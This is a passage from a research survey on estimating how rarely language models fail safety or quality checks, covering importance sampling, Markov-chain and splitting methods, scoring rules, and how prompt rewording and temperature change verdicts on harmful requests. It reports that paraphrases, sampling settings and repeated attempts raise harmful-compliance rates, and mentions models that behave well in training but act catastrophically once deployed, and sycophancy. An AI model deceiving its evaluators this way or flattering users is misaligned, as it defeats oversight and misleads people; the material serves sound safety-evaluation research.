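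The researchers also left out requests whose reference sample contained no failures, which distorts the comparison. A prompt that fails once in 100,000 runs has about a 10% chance of showing a failure in the reference sample. If it does, the reference estimate is at least ten times too high, and a correct importance-sampling estimate would look too low beside it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of the method's accuracy for failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure probability at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

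### Forecasting the worst of the unseen prompts

A developer can use the estimates for single prompts to forecast the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

To test this, the researchers had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. They estimated the failure probability of all 7,725 rewordings and used a random 30% of the estimates to forecast the highest values among the other 70%. The forecasts were close. Their measure of failure is also better than the one in most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because it covers every answer that the judge rejects rather than the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

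But this test was easier than a real forecast. Under a random split, almost every request has rewordings in both sets, so the "unseen" prompts mostly repeat requests from the first set. The second set was also only 2.3 times as large as the first, while deployment can involve millions of times as many prompts as a test. And because the values in both sets come from importance sampling, the comparison would not reveal an error that affects them all in the same way.

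The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface. Mistakes by its judge also carry over into its estimates. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The researchers give formulas for reasoning models and for longer conversations, which would require a simulated user, but have not tested them. Both settings could make the importance weights more variable, because each weight would be a product over more tokens.

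### Random prompts instead of random outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an earlier version of the problem in which only the prompt is random. They asked how often a random prompt would make the model choose a particular next token under greedy decoding, where each prompt either always produces that token or never does. The prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code.

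Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could find the true probabilities by brute force. For each model and each of eight kinds of prompt, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

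One of the two families of method they compared applies importance sampling to prompts. One version considers each position in the prompt separately and samples more often the tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. Another takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the other version did better on the smaller ones.

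The second family models the activations instead of searching for prompts. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and it barely beat guessing the same probability for every target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better, records the activations just before the model computes its logits and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real prompts yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This works well if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

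Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, but Wu and Hilton, who did this work at the Alignment Research Center, still want better methods of the second kind. Importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the failure, so it fails when those prompts are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. No one can feasibly find an input with a given hash, yet treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. They hope such reasoning could expose a model that behaves well in training but would act catastrophically once it recognised that it was in real use.

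They also want to train models to have lower estimated failure probabilities. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause failures and train on them. Training against an estimate based on activations could also reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

The hash example proves that the probability of some rare outputs is easier to estimate than the outputs are to find, but it is unclear whether this is true of the dangerous failures of language models. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Hilton, Paul Christiano and others published a method in 2026 that can beat sampling without drawing any samples, including on rare events. The method applies to wide networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

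### Rewriting answers with a Markov chain

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a study by physicists that also appeared at ICML in 2026, returns to random outputs from a fixed prompt. It replaces the judge's verdict with a numerical score φ(o) and samples from a tilted distribution that favours high scores. The probability of an output under this distribution is proportional to

P(o given i) × exp(b × φ(o)).

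Setting b = 0 gives the original model, and a larger b makes high-scoring outputs more common. To sample from this distribution, the researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each output as often as its probability requires:

1. Start with a complete answer from the model.
2. Cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
3. If the new answer scores at least as high, keep it. If it scores lower by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−b × d), and otherwise go back to the old answer.
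4. Repeat this thousands of times, then increase b and continue.
5. Combine the answers from all values of b, giving less weight to those that the tilting made more common.

With b = 2, for example, an answer that scores one point lower has a 13.5% chance of replacing the old one. The model's token probabilities cancel out in the third step because the model itself writes the new endings, so the method needs only the model's completions, not its weights. The last step is a form of importance sampling in which the second model is a mixture of all the tilted distributions.

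The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They generated about 400 million tokens with the chains and about as many with plain sampling, which produced 4.2 million stories. The chains reached texts that were much harder to read, with estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below what plain sampling could detect. Many of these texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, so counting repeated tokens might serve as a filter that needs little compute.

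The estimates for these extreme texts can't be checked against true probabilities, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals from independent chains and checked how much the estimates changed when they doubled the number of steps. Some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers consider the tail estimates probably right to within an order of magnitude.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches failure. If the judge gives only True or False, a near miss scores the same as a firm refusal, so the chain can't tell which answers are closer to failure. The researchers suggest replacing the judge with a graded substitute in such cases, but the method then works only as well as the substitute tracks real failures.

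### Copying promising answers

Weighted ensemble sampling needs neither a second model nor a tilted distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have the original model write every token, but they concentrate the work on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards failure:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
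2. Have the model extend each answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into bins according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Give every bin about the same number of answers by randomly copying answers in sparse bins and dropping some in crowded ones. Share each bin's total weight equally among the answers now in it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

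Suppose seven of eight unfinished answers look harmless and one looks alarming. After the fourth step, each bin holds four answers. Each harmless one has a weight of 7/32, and each copy of the alarming one has a weight of 1/32. If one copy of the alarming answer ends in failure and all the others pass, the estimate is 1/32, whereas the smallest nonzero estimate from eight plain samples is 1/8. Further rounds can produce far smaller weights.

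The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because copying and dropping leave each unfinished answer's expected weight unchanged, but poorly chosen bins make it noisier. With random bins, 91% of runs in one test gave an estimate of zero. The judge's score is less informative early on, when an answer may not yet contain anything harmful, so Liu and colleagues first sort the answers by the model's activations and switch to the judge's score later.

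In that test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a story, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Among about a million stories generated by plain sampling, 13 were toxic, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows estimates from runs of 14,336 samples each.

| Method | Average estimate over 40 runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
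| Importance sampling with a second model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plain sampling, calculated | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ |

The weighted ensemble's average is close to the reference rate, but a single run is unreliable because the standard deviation exceeds the estimate. The gain over plain sampling is modest, since plain sampling would need 2.16 times as many samples for the same precision. The second row shows the method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, whose estimates varied more than plain sampling's. This contrasts with the tenfold savings its developers report, but the method depends heavily on tuning, and here the developers of a competing method tuned it. The difference between the first two averages could easily be due to chance.

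Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request, with failure probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. Plain sampling can estimate probabilities this high, and for the two highest, their method's estimates varied between runs at least as much as plain sampling's would.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. One version of the weighted ensemble estimated 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ from its existing samples. Importance sampling gave only 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, probably because its second model was specialised in the original failures and produced too few of the new ones.

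### Splitting a rare event into common ones

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies a related idea, multilevel splitting, to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Let s be the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the target when s is above zero. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

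If one point in ten passes each of seven levels, the probability is 10⁻⁷, although no single step involves an event rarer than one in ten. The method works on activations:

1. Record the activations for random prompts and fit a distribution with heavy tails to them.
2. Take a set of points and choose a level that some of them exceed.
3. Discard the points below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
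4. Move the points in small random steps that stay above the level and remain plausible under the fitted distribution.
5. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of points that passed.

The method can therefore give an estimate without finding any prompt that produces the target. But some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any prompt, and any error in the fitted tail carries over to the estimate.

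Judging such methods requires a rule for scoring their errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error costs the same at any level of rarity. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, however, and searches for rare prompts often come back with zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

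The new study proposes a loss that stays finite:

p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. On average, a tester still does best by reporting an honest estimate. The table gives the loss for three errors when ε is a thousandth of the true probability.

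| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 59 | 993 |

Which method performs best depends on α. With α = 1.5, splitting beats Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties with it on the two-layer model. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition performs best because it tends to overestimate, and this setting penalises overestimates less. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer the more biased method. The penalty for a zero depends strongly on ε, but the researchers report that the rankings hold across four orders of magnitude of ε.

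### Estimates without a true value to check

These methods differ in what they require and in how far anyone has checked them.

| Method | What is random | What it needs | Rarest failures checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered model | Output | Model weights and a judge | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Markov chain | Output | Completions and a gradual score | About 1 in a million |
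| Weighted ensemble | Output | Continuations of partial answers, plus activations for the best results | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Importance sampling over prompts | Prompt | Model weights and the probability of each prompt | About 1 in a billion |
| Methods based on activations | Prompt | Activations for random prompts | About 1 in a billion |

The last two rows come from models with at most four layers and cover only single-token failures. Even there, the rarest reference probabilities are based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so their relative standard error is 48%. None of these checks covers a failure as rare as one in a million in a large modern model.

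When the true value is unknown, a high estimate is better evidence than a low one. Importance sampling and the weighted ensemble give unbiased estimates that are never negative. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence limit on the failure probability. For example, an estimate of 1% supports the claim that the prompt fails at least 0.05% of the time. This limit holds even if the second model or the bins fit badly. The tester can also confirm a high estimate with relatively few samples from the original model, because failures should soon appear.

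Unbiasedness provides no such upper limit. If B had been the system's only harmful answer in the first example, 999 out of 1,000 tests with the poorly matched second model would have given an estimate of zero. An estimate of 5 in a trillion may likewise mean either that failures are extremely rare or that the second model never produced the kind of answer that usually fails. Repeating the test with different second models can expose this problem if the results disagree, but they may all miss the same failures.

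The Markov chain and activation methods do not provide even the lower limit, because a chain is accurate only after enough steps and the activation methods depend on assumptions about the activations. The paper on the splitting method therefore calls the method's estimates diagnostic evidence and says that they do not certify safety.

BEAVER gives a guaranteed lower limit, but for long answers that limit is usually far too small to be useful, because each exact wording is so improbable.

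A tester who wants an upper limit without trusting a second model still has to use the zero-failure bound. After 500 outputs with no failures, that bound is 0.6%, even if importance sampling estimates the failure probability at one in a million.

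## Whether the verdict survives rewording the prompt

An acceptance probability a(i) is defined for one exact string i, but people usually want to know how a system handles a request. Users can ask for a summary of a contract in thousands of ways, and each wording is a separate prompt with its own acceptance probability. Sampling ten thousand outputs from one wording gives a precise estimate of that wording's probability but leaves the others unknown.

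Repeating a prompt cannot show whether the verdict would change if the prompt were reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave models the same biological data with two similar instructions for picking 20 genes. Sometimes each instruction produced nearly the same list on every run, but the two instructions' lists had few genes in common.

How to account for a change of wording in a verdict depends on who controls the wording. Ordinary users paraphrase freely, so their wordings belong to the prompt distribution. The developer of an application or benchmark chooses the template, which is the fixed text and layout around each question. The operator writes the system prompt, which often changes the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), for example, compares eight models on a law-school admission test under three set-ups: no system prompt, one that assigns an expert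 role and prescribes reasoning steps, and one that asks only for the letter of the answer. A model that responds differently to these is following different instructions. A well-behaved system should also react to a sentence that limits the scope of its task, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. Because the operator can fix the system prompt, evaluators can report it with the verdict, along with the sampling settings, and the operator can repeat the test after changing it.

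### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes 25 rewordings of each harmful request, discussed earlier as a test of forecasts. Grok-3, a model from xAI, wrote the rewordings, which were not meant to trick the tested models. Many had failure probabilities that differed from the original request's by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the importance-sampling estimates for two randomly chosen requests.

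| Model | First request, original | First request, highest of 25 rewrites | Second request, original | Second request, highest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Phi-4's failure probability on the first request rose by a factor of 300 million, but that factor depends on the unconfirmed estimate of 5 in a trillion. To check the higher estimates, the researchers drew 100 ordinary outputs from the original wording and 100 from the rewrite with the highest estimate, for each request in a subset of 100. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

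Each comparison is between the original wording and the highest-scoring of 25 rewrites. Even if the original were no different in kind from the rewrites, at least one rewrite would score higher 96% of the time (25 times in 26). The results show that failure probabilities vary widely between wordings, but not that rewording makes a model less safe on average. The results also depend on the style of a single rewriting model, which refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity.

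A wide spread across wordings is enough to undermine a verdict based on the original wording. If users chose at random among the 26 wordings of the first request, Phi-4's average failure probability would be at least 0.0015/26, or about 1 in 17,000. A single wording accounts for nearly all of that minimum.

### Early studies of formats and templates

Researchers first studied this sensitivity in tests of ability. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote a grammar that splits a prompt into fields, such as a passage and an answer, and lists the allowed separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering. They treat two formats as equivalent if they have the same fields and labels and differ only in these choices.

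"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread between the best and the worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several open models, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. Changing the format sometimes reversed which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

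In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions themselves, testing 20 models on 39 tasks with about 6.5 million graded answers. In a task that asked for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46. These figures are rough because there are only 26 letters to test. But on 15 of 25 tasks, the researchers found two paraphrases that put the models in mostly opposite orders.

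Testing every question with every template is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the results from a small share of the combinations. It gives each template s a quality θ(s) and each question q a difficulty β(q), and assumes that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(s) − β(q)))).

For example, if a template's quality exceeds a question's difficulty by 1, the model answers correctly 73% of the time. PromptEval fits the qualities and difficulties to the combinations the tester has run and predicts the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, it closely estimated the spread of accuracy over 100 templates, using as many evaluations as it takes to run two of them in full.

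Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Within a single subject, accuracy typically varied by about 10 points between the best and worst templates. Accuracy averaged over all subjects varied much less, and the same model came first under every template. Since MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject, answers that change haphazardly between templates could cause part of the 10-point spread but cancel out over the whole benchmark.

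### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Part of the measured sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined two common scoring methods. One compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, without using a written answer. The other searches the output for an exact string, so it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Sclar and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues had both relied heavily on methods like these.

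Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. On a science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the older scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the new judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A mathematics scorer written to recognise equivalent expressions was already about as stable as the language-model judge, so the older scoring failed mainly because it was too rigid.

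They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. In their own human check, people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The other 27% of questions received both correct and incorrect answers, even though the models used greedy decoding.

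Models trained to reason before answering may be more robust to rewording. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports no significant difference between two wordings of the prompt in how well three such models followed formatting rules in their reasoning. Testing two wordings on one narrow skill is too little evidence for the paper's suggestion that such models are largely insensitive to wording.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes, including typos, stray characters around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

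| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were far less sensitive to stray characters than the small Llama model, but typing errors still lowered their scores by several points. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. The models had to reply with an answer letter, so the objection to rigid scoring may apply here too.

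Romanou and colleagues also report that rewording accounts for up to half of the variance in some models' results. They acknowledge that running each wording only once mixes the effect of wording with that of sampling. A model that answers a question correctly half the time under every wording is not sensitive to wording, yet one run per wording would still produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Only repeated runs of each wording can separate the two effects.

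Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) partially attempted this for safety in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave five models 370 harmful requests at temperature 0, with each request in its original English and in four other forms: a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

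The average rate of harmful answers changed little between forms, and no form was the most dangerous for every model, but different requests failed in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of requests in their original wording, its worst single form, but to 27.8% in at least one of the five forms. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one other. PromptEval's formula cannot represent this pattern, because it assumes a better template improves the chance of success on every question.

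More attempts give more chances to fail, so Zhou and colleagues also sent each request five times in its original wording. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. Random variation cannot explain those models' new failures, but the check did not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. Rewording also caused new refusals for 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts, which suggests rewording makes responses less consistent in both directions.

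Together, these studies suggest that newer models' averages change less under rewording than the early work implied, but verdicts on individual requests still often depend on the wording.

### Turning several wordings into one verdict

Suppose a request has five wordings, with acceptance probabilities of 99.5% for the original and 99%, 98%, 96% and 70% for the others. The tester knows these values exactly and requires at least 95%.

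| Rule | Value | Verdict | What the verdict claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the original wording | 99.5% | Pass | The system handles this exact prompt |
| Average, all wordings equally common | 92.5% | Fail | How often the request succeeds if users choose a wording at random |
| Average, original used 90% of the time | 98.6% | Pass | How often it succeeds with that pattern of use |
| Lower quartile | 96% | Pass | At least three quarters of the wordings do this well |
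| Every wording must reach 95% | 70% | Fail | No wording in the set falls below the threshold |

Fixing the prompt is reasonable when an application inserts each user's text into an unchanging template. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers of such applications compare models using each model's best template, and confirm the choice on new examples. Results from the best template can be a poor guide to how well a chatbot will perform, because its users write their own instructions. On a rhyming task, two models each reached 74% with their best templates but averaged 17% and 15% across all templates.

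An average over paraphrases is the ordinary pass rate with a more detailed prompt distribution. It suits failures whose harms add up, if the paraphrases are weighted by how often they occur in real use. Changing only the weights can change the verdict, as the two averages in the table show.

Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95% quantile to show what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile to show the low end for a user without that skill. A low quantile does not depend on how badly the wordings below it do, so the 70% in the example could fall to zero without changing the lower quartile. With 20 or fewer wordings, the 5% quantile is the lowest value. The quantiles Polo and colleagues use also describe each template's average over many questions, which can hide a question that fails under only one template.

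Requiring every wording to pass applies the worst-prompt rule to paraphrases. This suits requests where one unlucky phrasing could cause serious harm, but it takes many outputs. In the example, a tester who sampled one output per wording would see no failure 65% of the time. Showing that each of the 7,725 rewrites in the Grok-3 experiment has an acceptance probability of at least 99% would take 299 outputs per rewrite, or about 2.3 million in total, all of them acceptable.

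### Who chooses the paraphrases

Every rule except the first depends on the set of wordings, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose it. A developer could select paraphrases that the model handles well, while a critic could keep rewording the prompt until the model fails, which turns a test of ordinary use into a search for attacks. Publishing the procedure for generating wordings before testing begins limits both practices. Sclar and colleagues' grammar provides such a procedure for formats, but there is no comparable list of all the ways people might phrase a request.

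A few wordings chosen by researchers cannot represent all the others. *AfriSyCo* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user asserts, and measured the effect of assertive phrasing with three families of prompts. The effect was 42.5 points with one family, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with the third. The researchers treat the average, 30.4 points, as a result for those three families only.

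Drawing wordings at random from a source allows a broader claim, about all of that source's wordings. If 25 random wordings all meet the threshold, up to 11% of the source's wordings could still miss it under the zero-failure bound. Language models tend to write clean, standard sentences. Romanou and colleagues offer this as one reason why paraphrases from GPT-4o did little harm to most models' performance, while typing errors did more. A set written by a language model may therefore understate the variety of real users' prompts.

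A paraphrase must also preserve the request. For questions with a known answer, Romanou and colleagues checked that each change left the correct answer the same and removed no necessary information, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all of that information. Mizrahi and colleagues, who used an older model to write paraphrases, found that 90% were correct on one benchmark and 84% on another. Removing the faulty paraphrases hardly affected their rankings of models, but could easily change the result of a rule that depends on the lowest value. If one paraphrase in ten is faulty, a set of 25 has a 93% chance of containing at least one.

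It is harder to tell whether two harmful requests mean the same thing. The paper on the Grok-3 experiment describes its rewrites as generally equivalent to the originals, but one published rewrite drops the second of two questions, and another omits the user's stated wish to trick a shop. A model might reasonably treat the milder version differently. Zhou and colleagues had a judge rate whether each reworded request kept the original intent. Counting only those that did lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes in meaning explain little of that result.

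Rewording a prompt can give a model useful information even when the topic stays the same. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses five paraphrases of each harmless request to test whether models accept some phrasings and refuse others. Some paraphrases use softer or harsher keywords, and a harsher word can justify more caution. So before counting a changed response as a failure, an evaluator has to decide whether the judge should accept the same answers for both wordings.

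## Whether the verdict survives a change of sampling settings

Even with the same prompt, a test at one temperature or truncation setting may be weak evidence of how the model behaves at another.

### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose a model chooses between two opening tokens, and the judge rejects every answer that begins with one of them. At temperature 1, this failing token has a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. At temperature T, softmax raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared, and the probability falls to about 0.0001%. At T = 2 the odds are reduced to their square root, about 1 to 32, and the probability rises to 3.1%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes the failure about 30,000 times as likely.

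Raising the temperature can also make a failure less likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 the opening token "Sure" has a probability of 40% and always leads to a harmful answer, while three tokens that start a refusal have probabilities of 22%, 20% and 18%. The model refuses 60% of the time, but "Sure" is still the most probable first token. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the harmful answer more likely, and under greedy decoding the model gives it every time.

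| Setting | Failure probability, failing token at 0.1% | Failure probability, failing token at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.0001% | 57% |
| T = 1 | 0.1% | 40% |
| T = 2 | 3.1% | 32% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.8 | 0% | 49% |

Truncation methods such as top-p remove the least probable tokens, whether or not the judge would reject the answers they lead to. This removes a failure that depends on a rare token, but it makes a harmful answer more likely when the token removed is the model's least common way of refusing.

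Truncation can also make the failure probability jump. If p is 0.99 and truncation is applied after temperature, top-p excludes the rare failing token at every temperature up to about 1.5. Just above that, the accepted token's probability drops below 99%, so top-p readmits the failing token and the failure probability goes from zero to 1%. Tests at temperatures 1 and 1.5 would find no failures and so would not reveal the jump.

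The effect of temperature on a whole answer also depends on the tokens after the opening. Useful instructions for something dangerous may need hundreds of suitable tokens in a row. A high temperature can make the model more likely to start such an answer but less likely to finish it coherently. A judge that checks only for harm will accept the garbled result, while one that also requires coherence will reject it. Raising the temperature can therefore lower the first judge's failure rate and raise the second's.

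### Refusals under twenty settings

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how often a change of temperature or random seed alters a verdict. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

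Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. With three labels, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of prompts. That average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as unsafe, and to 11.4% when partial help counted as safe.

The average share of prompts whose label changed with the seed alone rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The figure for temperature 0 is surprising because greedy decoding ignores the seed. Larsen compared the outputs and found that the text itself often differed. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

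The judge sampled its own labels, which caused some of the remaining changes. At temperature 0, Qwen's five answers were identical for 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them, so it caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 changes. At that rate, it would cause about 51 changes across all 876 prompts, although prompts with identical answers may not be typical. The 7.8% is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the models vary. The rise to 19.4% is better evidence that temperature has an effect, provided the judge was about equally inconsistent throughout.

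Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, based on an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B in which the majority label of three random answers matched that of all 20 for 95% of prompts. But that analysis pools answers from different temperatures, while most tests use only one. A single answer at temperature 0 matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time, while three answers at temperature 1 matched the five-seed majority 94.8% of the time.

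Even these figures overstate how reliable small samples are. Whenever three of the five answers agree, they are the majority, so the comparison counts them as correct regardless of what the model would answer in another hundred runs.

The majority label is also the wrong target for most of the rules in this field. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, the majority label is "refusal". A test of three samples would give that label 90% of the time, and 51% of such tests would include no harmful answer. A tester needs 14 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Three samples may be enough to find a model's usual response, but they don't show that a prompt is safe.

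In Larsen's results, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of prompt and model. For half of those 454 pairs, someone who kept resending the prompt would need an average of two attempts or fewer to get full compliance.

### A stable average with unstable prompts

The labels became less consistent as the temperature rose, but Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that its answers had become less coherent and therefore less useful.

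Broadwater's repeated-sampling tests also show that a higher temperature can raise or lower the average failure rate. In the calibration test, Gemma 3n's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In the main comparison, which went up to temperature 0.8, the rates for GPT-4o, Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5 7B changed little, while the rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% to about 3%.

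That fall depends largely on Broadwater's decision to count incoherent text as a failure. At temperature 0, incoherent text made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS 20B's outputs, while harmful answers and failures to refuse made up only 1.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from less incoherent text rather than safer answers. The incoherence may be due to greedy decoding, which often produces repetitive text, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*. If the judge had ignored incoherence, the failure rate would have started at 1.7% and might not have fallen.

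Chouldechova and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an average can hide what happens to individual prompts. They repeated a 2023 experiment in which Huang and colleagues tried to make models answer harmful requests by changing only the generation settings. Huang and colleagues concluded that models were more vulnerable under some settings than others. But their 89% success rate, discussed earlier, was based on 392 outputs per request, eight from each of 49 settings, so it combined the effect of the settings with that of repeated attempts.

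To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 outputs for each of 100 requests under every setting, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful output in 49 rose with the temperature and with looser truncation. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

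A hypothetical set of 100 requests shows how these results fit together.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 100% on 20 requests, 0% on 80 | 60% on 20 requests, 10% on 80 |
| Average failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Requests with mixed verdicts in five outputs | 0% | 51% |
| Requests with at least one failure in 49 outputs | 20% | 99.5% |
| Chance that all ten outputs for a random request pass | 80% | 28% |

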